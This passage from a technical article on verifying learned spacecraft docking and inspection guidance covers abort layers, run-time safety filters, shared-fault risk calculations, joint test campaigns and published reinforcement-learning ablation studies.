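There is no safe escape in the last few metres. The servicing spacecraft in the CORTEX simulations, for example, needs about 2.6 m to stop from 10 cm/s. Closer than that, the third statement is false however good the abort layer is, so the safety argument needs another basis. The builder could hand the last stretch to simple model-based guidance, or show that the AI guidance cannot do much harm in the remaining distance. If the AI guidance commanded full thrust towards the port from 2.6 m, the same spacecraft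 would arrive at about 15 cm/s, about 50% faster than the highest speed in the docking standard's range. The builder could ask the port's manufacturer whether the port would survive that. A more powerful spacecraft would need a thrust limit near the port before anyone could make the same case.

The guidance can prevent an escape without crossing a limit on distance or speed, by using up the propellant or leaving the chaser spinning. The first ATV's escape burn lasted 200 seconds. In a burn that long, a spacecraft turning at 1.8° per second would make one full rotation, and if nothing stopped the spin, thrust in opposite directions would cancel out and leave it with almost no escape speed. The abort layer therefore needs a limit on propellant, and either a limit on rotation or thrusters that can stop the spin before the burn. The guidance must also be unable to switch off the abort layer or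 change its limits.

A safe place to wait is easier to provide near a space station, where controllers have 24 hours to plan the next manoeuvre and practise planning it. A small company with few ground stations may need more time, and would then have to show that its escape paths stay clear for that long.

All five statements also depend on models of the spacecraft and its orbit, so the builder needs test data showing that the thrusters, delays and sensor errors are within the ranges the argument assumes.

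### Why the guidance still needs evidence of its own

Hobbs and colleagues, who are among the strongest advocates of safety filters, write that a filter should add to confidence in safety, "not provide a substitute for having some level of confidence" in the main controller. They do not go as far as the strict version of the argument, under which a panel would ignore how good the guidance is.

No abort layer works every time, so the collision risk also depends on how often the guidance brings the chaser into danger. Suppose the abort layer fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases in which the chaser needs it. If the guidance brings the chaser into danger on 1 approach in 10, the collision risk is 1 in 10,000 approaches. If it does so on 1 approach in 1,000, the risk with the same abort layer is 100 times lower, at 1 in a million.

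For a crewed capsule, NASA limits the mean probability of losing the crew to 1 in 200 for a whole mission, and to 1 in 500 for launch and return combined. A capsule that just met both limits would have a risk of about 3 in 1,000 left for a stay in orbit of up to 210 days. A collision risk of 1 in 10,000 would use a thirtieth of that, which a panel might or might not accept. NASA also cautions that calculated probabilities alone are not enough to show that a system is safe.

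Frequent aborts can also end a mission, even without a collision. NASA requires a capsule to be able to try again 90 minutes after a failed docking, and once more 24 hours after the first attempt. If the third attempt also fails, the crew returns to Earth. If the guidance aborted 1 approach in 10, and each abort were independent of the others, all three attempts would fail on only 1 mission in 1,000.

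Repeated failures of learned guidance may share a cause, though. NASA chose 90 minutes between attempts partly because it is close to the station's orbital period, so the lighting repeats. That helps a crew that has planned for certain lighting. But if the guidance uses a camera and glare caused the first attempt to fail, the second attempt may meet the same glare. In the worst case, all three attempts would fail on nearly 1 mission in 10, even though the abort layer worked perfectly each time. That is more than five times the 1 in 55 that NASA allows for losing a mission from all causes.

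NASA's order of preference for dealing with hazards supports the same conclusion. Builders should first try to remove a hazard through the design, then add automatic safety devices, then warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. An abort layer is an automatic safety device, so it belongs to the second step. A builder who has made no effort to show that the guidance is sound has skipped the first step, and a panel could reasonably ask for an explanation.

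The abort layer greatly reduces how much evidence the guidance needs. Without one, showing a collision rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean simulations. With one, the builder could aim to show that the guidance brings the chaser into danger on fewer than 1 approach in 100, which takes about 300 clean runs, and that the abort layer fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, which takes about 3,000. The two rates multiply to the same 1 in 100,000, with at least 90% confidence that both hold.

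That multiplication is valid only if the abort layer is as reliable in the situations the guidance leads to as it was in the 3,000 test emergencies. If the same glare causes a guidance error and prevents the abort layer from detecting the danger, the real collision risk could be close to 1 in 100, and neither set of runs would show it.

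## How the guidance and the abort layer are tested together

Guidance and a safety layer can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained docking networks in simulation and tested them with and without run-time filters. One group of networks docked in 80% of three-dimensional attempts without a filter, but in only 3% with one of the filters, because it overrode their commands at every step. The fault was probably in the filter, since all five groups of networks docked in about 3% of attempts with it, and tests of the guidance alone could not have revealed it.

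An abort layer can trigger false aborts when the guidance flies close to a limit. Suppose the abort rule takes one reading a second and triggers after three in a row above the limit, with independent measurement errors. If the guidance flies three standard deviations of measurement error below the limit, about 1 in 200,000 half-hour approaches will end in a false abort. If a filter lets the chaser settle one standard deviation below the limit, a false abort will come after about five minutes on average.

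A filter can push the chaser into positions that the network never reached in training. After the filter moves the chaser sideways around a keep-out zone, for example, the network's next command may be worse. A sensor shared by the guidance and abort layers is more dangerous, because one bad reading can disable both, as on DART.

### The combined risk

The risk of a collision in one approach is

P(collision) = P(hazard) × P(abort fails given hazard) + P(false abort) × P(collision given false abort)

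A hazard here is an approach that would end in a collision unless aborted. The second term covers a chaser that was on a safe approach but hits something during an abort.

With a hazard rate of 1% and an abort failure rate of 0.1%, the first term is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that 5% of the hazards come from a fault that also disables the abort layer, such as a false range from a sensor that both layers use. The abort fails in all of those cases and in 0.1% of the others:

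P(abort fails given hazard) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

The collision risk is then about 1 in 2,000, some fifty times higher. Making the abort layer ten times as reliable against all other faults would reduce this by less than 2%. Engineers would have to cut the shared fault from 1 hazard in 20 to 1 in 1,000 to bring its contribution to the risk down to 1 in 100,000.

Separate tests can easily miss such a fault, and even 300 complete test approaches would have only about a 14% chance of producing one of these collisions.

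The second term limits how cautious the abort layer should be. Suppose 2% of approaches end in a false abort and 1 false abort in 10,000 leads to a collision, which adds 2 in a million to the risk. Tightening the limits might halve the abort layer's failure rate but raise false aborts to 10% of approaches. Without the shared fault, the first term would fall by 5 in a million and the second would rise by 8 in a million, so the tighter limits would make a collision more likely.

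### What to record in every run

Each of the usual measures can look good for a bad reason, so engineers need to report them together, from the same runs.

| Measure | How to count it | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Docking success | Share of approaches that make contact within the port's limits | The chaser may have broken other limits on the way |
| Limit violations | How often, how far and how long, for each limit separately | A chaser that never approaches breaks none |
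| Filter interventions | Number and size of corrections | A low count can mean good guidance or a filter that reacts too little |
| Missed aborts | Dangerous approaches that the abort layer did not break off in time | An abort layer that ends every approach has none |
| False aborts | Safe approaches that the abort layer broke off | An abort layer that never acts has none |
| Fuel | Total velocity change, including corrections and escapes | A chaser that gives up early uses little |
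| Closest distance after an abort | Smallest distance over the whole period for which the escape must be safe | It leaves out dangerous approaches that triggered no abort |

All of these counts should use the simulator's true positions, not the chaser's own estimates, which can be as wrong as DART's were.

Engineers can tell a false abort from a justified one by simulating what would have happened without the abort. When the abort triggers, the test program copies the whole simulation, lets one copy abort, and lets the other continue with the abort layer switched off. The abort was false if the second copy docks within every limit, and justified if it hits the target. Later sensor noise can change the outcome, so the program should run the second copy several times with different noise. Nobody can fly the same real approach both ways, so hardware tests can show that an abort works but not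 whether it was necessary.

### Training with and without a filter

Hamilton and colleagues' 2022 ablation study is still the most detailed of the published tests described here, although it is now dated. An ablation study removes or changes one part of a system at a time to find out what each part contributes. The team trained ten networks for each of 88 combinations of task, filter, training method and learning algorithm, or 880 in all. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking in two and three dimensions. The team tested every trained network with its filter on and off.

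In the docking tasks, the chaser started at rest 100 to 150 m from the target. It counted as docked once it came within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s, so the tests stopped well short of contact. The filters enforced a speed limit of 0.2 + 2n·r and a cap of 10 m/s on each axis.

The table gives the two-dimensional docking results for an implicit switching filter. All the networks were trained with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The step counts are averages per attempt.

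| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps overridden, filter on | Steps over a limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 of 629 | 144 of 321 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 0.6 of 709 | 1 of 697 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 of 483 | 148 of 176 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 108 of 605 | 148 of 415 |
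| Filter, learning from its corrected commands | 2% | 0% | 456 of 706 | 90 of 133 |

Hamilton and colleagues call a network dependent on its filter if it performs much worse without the filter. The networks trained with this filter and no penalty were clearly dependent, since their success rate fell from 92% to 34% when the filter was removed. Overall, the team concluded that networks sometimes become dependent, because the result varied with the random starting point of the training.

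They attribute dependence on the filter to training with one, but the networks in the first row of the table trained without a filter, and their success rate still fell from 73% with the filter on to 27% with it off. Neither group was penalized for speeding, so training gave neither an incentive to learn the limit. Networks that trained without a filter but were penalized for each violation did about equally well with the filter on or off.

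A network can also depend on the filter even if it docks about as often without it. In tests of an explicit switching filter, networks trained without a penalty docked in 85% of attempts with the filter and 83% without it, but without it they exceeded a limit on 155 of 230 steps. Adding a penalty during training cut this to about one step per attempt.

The penalty did not always work, as the fourth row shows, possibly because it was small. It subtracted 0.001 points for each step with an intervention, so 108 such steps subtracted about 0.11 points, while docking added 1 point. In the networks that were penalized for violations, exceeding the speed limit subtracted at least 0.1 points per step. The team left the effect of the penalty's size to later work.

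The experiment also contains a mismatch that a joint test should catch. At 20 m, the speed limit allows 0.241 m/s, but the simulation counts anything above 0.2 m/s at that distance as a crash. A chaser held exactly at the filter's limit would therefore fail the docking test.

Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with a penalty and no filter, unless the training itself has to be safe. Training for docking usually doesn't have to be safe, because the crashes happen in a simulator.

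### Inspection in simulation and with drones

The next experiments replaced docking with inspection, in which the chaser flies around the target and photographs it. Inspection needs much of the same safety equipment, but it doesn't end with the chaser deliberately flying on a collision course with the target.

Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, gave a network control of a spacecraft's movement and rotation. The network had to inspect 95% of a set of weighted points on a sphere with a 10 m radius. An optimising filter enforced nine kinds of limit, including limits on collisions, speed, passive safety, pointing, temperature and battery charge. The team trained ten networks with the filter and ten without, then tested each on the same 100 starting conditions.

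| Result | Trained and tested without filter | Trained and tested with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time over any limit | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Velocity change | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Time to finish | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |

Both groups of networks typically reached the inspection goal. The filter greatly reduced violations, but the networks with the filter used 46% more fuel. They also exceeded the speed cap on individual axes, which the other networks never did. The team attributes these small violations to conflicts between limits, which the filter resolved by relaxing the less important ones.

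The team tested each network only in the condition it had trained in, with or without the filter. The results therefore cannot separate the filter's effect on the flight from its effect on what the network learned, or show whether the networks depended on the filter. Testing both groups with the filter on and off would have answered both questions.

The team tested the filter separately, behind a classical controller that deliberately pushed the spacecraft towards its limits. The filter kept the spacecraft within every limit for 2,000 simulated seconds. Such a controller is a much harder test of a safety layer than good guidance would be.

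The same research group then tried inspection networks on quadrotor drones, which Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) describe in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*. Each drone flew inside a cage and copied the path of a simulated spacecraft, usually at a scale of 1.5 cm in the laboratory to 1 m in orbit. In six flights, the network and filter used simulated positions, and the drone only followed. The team repeated three of the flights with positions measured by cameras, so the drone's real movements affected the next command.

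One of the repeated flights used a controller that steered straight for the target. With simulated positions, the filter stopped the simulated spacecraft 10 m away, although the drone following it came closer. With measured positions, both crossed the 10 m limit and then settled around it. Because the filter prevented a collision but still allowed the limit to be crossed, engineers would need to set the limit some way outside the minimum safe distance.

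In another flight, the filter often slowed a network that had trained without it. The spacecraft then flew a tighter orbit, missed some inspection points and used 10 m/s less delta-v. In the six-degree-of-freedom simulations, however, the networks with a filter used 5 m/s more. Engineers therefore have to measure a filter's effect on fuel use for each combination of network and filter.

When the network used measured positions, sensor noise made its thrust commands fluctuate rapidly, and the drone drifted towards the cage wall. The laboratory's own collision filter then took over and prevented a collision, but it also pushed the drone off the network's intended path. Because a test rig's protection can disturb results, the test log should record every time it acts. The tests included only one flight in each condition, so they exposed problems but could not measure how often those problems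 occur.

### The wider programme and its successors

All three studies contributed to a US Air Force research programme that started with docking and moved on to inspection. Its 2025 summary, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, concludes from the ablation study that networks become dependent on a filter unless the reward penalises interventions. The penalty's mixed results suggest that the more cautious answer, "sometimes", is right.

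The programme also ran its inspection networks and filters on computers suitable for space, including radiation-tolerant ones. The networks and most versions of the filter finished in well under 2 milliseconds. The filter ran faster when the network's commands were already safe, so timing tests with good guidance underestimate the delay in an emergency. Engineers should measure that delay using guidance that issues unsafe commands.

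Operators in this programme can change the safety limits during a mission, reorder their priorities or switch them off. If operators could switch each of the filter's 14 limits on or off independently, there would be 16,384 combinations, not counting changes to the limits' values. A test campaign can cover only a small number of these, so operators should be restricted to settings that engineers have tested.

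These studies are about filters, and none tested a separate abort layer with its own range sensor. They therefore provide evidence about how networks respond to correction but very little about how often an abort would succeed.

More recent work on filters supports training the network and the filter together. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a network that does not take its filter into account may keep attempting unsafe actions, and proves that training behind a filter need not reduce the best achievable performance. In robotics, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in operation, so the network learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) reports that performance fell and safety got slightly worse when training no longer accounted for the filter's corrections.

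This differs from Hamilton and colleagues' advice to train without a filter because they wanted networks that still work if the filter is gone, while the newer studies measure how well the network and filter work together. Docking needs both, since the filter will normally be there but its solver can fail, and a network that depends on it would then be at its most dangerous. Training with the filter and a penalty for violations is a reasonable compromise, provided that engineers test the network with and without the filter.

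*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (Yang and Ben-Larbi, 2026) added the filter only after training. The task was to turn a spacecraft without pointing its instrument at a forbidden part of the sky, and the reward included a heavy penalty for entering that zone. Such a penalty reduces how often a network needs its filter, but Monte Carlo simulations showed that the penalty alone could not guarantee that the network stayed out of the zone. With the filter added, the network stayed out.

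Penalties can also be too harsh, as Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) found in *SCoCaT* with a simulated small satellite. They started with a training method like the Ice2Thrust policy's, in which a violation can cancel all later rewards. The satellite had to slow below 5 cm/s within half a metre of the docking point, so it risked a violation only there. If each step near the port carried a 30% chance of losing all later reward, hovering outside would score better unless each step at the port earned about 43 times as much as a step outside.

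The networks learned to hover, with 97.1% compliance with the limits, but they entered the docking corridor in only 3.7% of attempts and never finished docking. After the team added a separate training signal for successful docking that violations could not cancel, the satellite completed 79.4% of its dockings with 94.5% compliance. A comparison based only on compliance would therefore have favored the version that never docked. The drop in compliance came entirely from a rule about keeping the target in view, which the team considers less critical.

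Arora and colleagues use no run-time filter, arguing that filters and monitors need too much computing for small satellites. The Air Force programme's timing results weaken that argument, at least for filters of the size it tested. The Ice2Thrust policy also has no monitor. Without a monitor, the network has to provide all of the safety, and there is no combination of guidance and monitor to test.

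### A joint campaign in four stages

Before a test campaign starts, engineers should freeze the network's weights, the filter's settings, the abort limits and all the software between them. They then add one part at a time to the tests, so they can tell where a problem comes from.

To test the guidance alone, the network flies simulated approaches with the filter and abort layer connected but unable to act. Both log when they would have intervened, and the simulator records what happens without the intervention. By the rule of three, 300 approaches without a hazard would support a hazard rate below 1%. If a hazard occurs, the test program saves the simulation state from shortly before it.

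Engineers next test the abort layer alone, using deliberately bad guidance. This guidance should thrust at full power towards the target from every distance, stop braking halfway, spin the chaser before the escape burn, and waste propellant. It should also produce less obvious failures, such as flying just below each limit or leaving the chaser on the slow drift that brings it back one orbit later. Engineers then start runs from the hazardous situations saved in the first stage, because invented failures may differ from those the network causes. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

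Each run has to continue after the escape burn. For the space station, it has to track the chaser for 24 simulated hours and record its closest distance to the structure.

The third stage of testing repeats the same starting conditions and random errors with four versions of the system: guidance alone, guidance with the filter, guidance with the abort layer, and all three together. Because the conditions and errors are the same, any difference in results between two versions must come from the filter or the abort layer. For example, if the filter prevents many failed approaches but doubles the false aborts, its speed limit is probably too close to the abort limit.

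Collisions should be too rare at this stage to compare directly, so engineers can compare how late the abort layer reacts, and how much clearance it leaves, under the real guidance and under the bad guidance. If it does noticeably worse under the real guidance, the failure rate from the second stage no longer applies.

**Both with injected faults.** The last stage breaks sensors, thrusters and timing on purpose. The faults should include those that both layers might share.

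| Injected fault | Acceptable response |
|---|---|
| The camera repeats an old image | The abort layer notices the image's age or a disagreement with its own range sensor |
| The main range estimate is 20% too long | The independent range reading triggers an abort |
| The measured velocity is wrong by 0.6 m/s, as on DART | The abort layer acts on the true closing speed |
| One thruster stays open | The remaining thrusters can still carry out a safe escape |
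| All thrusters deliver half their force | The chaser still brakes or escapes with enough clearance |
| Guidance commands arrive two seconds late | The chaser stays within its limits or aborts |
| The filter's solver finds no answer | The backup controller takes over, or the chaser aborts |
| The main computer stops | The abort layer fires its stored burn without it |

The time of the fault matters as much as its type. A stuck thruster at 200 m leaves minutes to respond, but the same fault during the escape burn may turn the chaser back towards the target. If engineers choose 12 faults and 10 distances at which each could begin, they have 120 single-fault cases to test. A chaser approaching a space station must survive two failures, so they also have to test 6,600 combinations of two different faults. Running each combination with 100 sets of random errors takes 660,000 approaches. At an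 hour each, these would take 75 years in real time, so most have to run in fast simulation.

A smaller set of tests should then run on the flight computers, with real sensors where possible. Hobbs and colleagues recommend saving hardware tests for high-risk cases and final designs, and suggest that these tests could inject faults such as failed sensors and actuators. They had not yet done this for their pointing network.

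When a crew or controllers can command an abort, the test should include them. Their displays should show the same false data they would see in flight, except where an independent camera or sensor feeds the display. The test can then measure whether they notice the fault, how long they take and whether their abort command still works. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest measuring operators' workload and situational awareness, which matters here because a busy operator may miss the one correct display.

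### Finding rare failures without millions of runs

Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation spends nearly all its time on uneventful approaches. If a camera freezes in 1 approach in 2,000, a campaign of 3,000 approaches will contain only one or two frozen cameras. Fault injection can put one in every run. If 3,000 approaches with a frozen camera produce no collision, the risk given that fault is below about 0.1%, and its contribution to the overall risk is below 1 in 2 million. Engineers can add up the contributions of separate faults:

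P(collision) = Σ P(fault i) × P(collision given fault i)

The sum must include a case with no fault, and combinations of faults need their own terms.

Importance sampling does something similar for conditions that vary from run to run. The simulator draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then gives each of those runs less weight. Suppose glare affects 1% of real approaches but half of 10,000 simulated ones. Each glare run gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If 50 of the glare runs and none of the others end in a collision, the estimated risk is 50 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 10,000. An ordinary campaign of the same size would average one collision, far too few to estimate a rate.

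A third method, splitting, suits failures that build up gradually. Suppose 1 approach in 100 crosses the filter's speed limit, and 1 in 100 of those also crosses the abort limit. Ordinary simulation needs about 10,000 approaches to produce one that crosses both. With splitting, the simulator saves the state when an approach crosses the first limit and restarts 100 copies from there with new random errors. It then needs only about 200 runs, but the copies share a history, so they provide weaker evidence than independent approaches. Splitting helps little with a sudden fault, such as a computer crash, because the approach crosses no earlier limit where the simulator could make copies.

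Engineers can also add the cases that adaptive stress testing finds, if they can estimate how often each would occur. Every result depends on such estimates. If glare affects 5% of approaches instead of 1%, the risk in the example is five times higher.

### Results that should block a flight

Engineers should write down the grounds for refusing a flight before they see any test results. Otherwise, a team under schedule pressure can dismiss each failure as unrealistic.

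A flight should not go ahead if any single fault could both cause a hazard and disable the abort layer, even if engineers think the fault is rare. The fault's probability is usually the least certain number in the calculation, and a separate sensor or computer can often remove the problem. A flight to a crewed station should also not go ahead if any combination of two faults could cause a collision capable of disabling the station.

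If a fault begins after the point of no return, the chaser should still reach the port at a speed, angle and misalignment the port can withstand. If it can't, engineers have to change the final approach or the chaser's thrust limit before it flies.

If a collision happens without an injected fault, engineers should stop the test campaign until they know why, even if the overall collision rate is still within the allowed limit. They should do the same if an escape passes too close to the target, because a slightly different error could have caused a collision.

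The upper end of the risk estimate's uncertainty range should meet the risk target. A best estimate of 1 in 100,000 is not good enough if the data are also consistent with 1 in 5,000. False aborts need a separate limit, based on how many attempts the mission can make and how much risk each escape maneuver adds.

Finally, the flight should not go ahead while any difference between simulation and hardware remains unexplained, even if the hardware run ended safely. If a real thruster responds half a second later than the simulated one, every simulated escape in the campaign began half a second earlier than it would in flight. The engineers then have to correct the simulator and repeat the affected runs.
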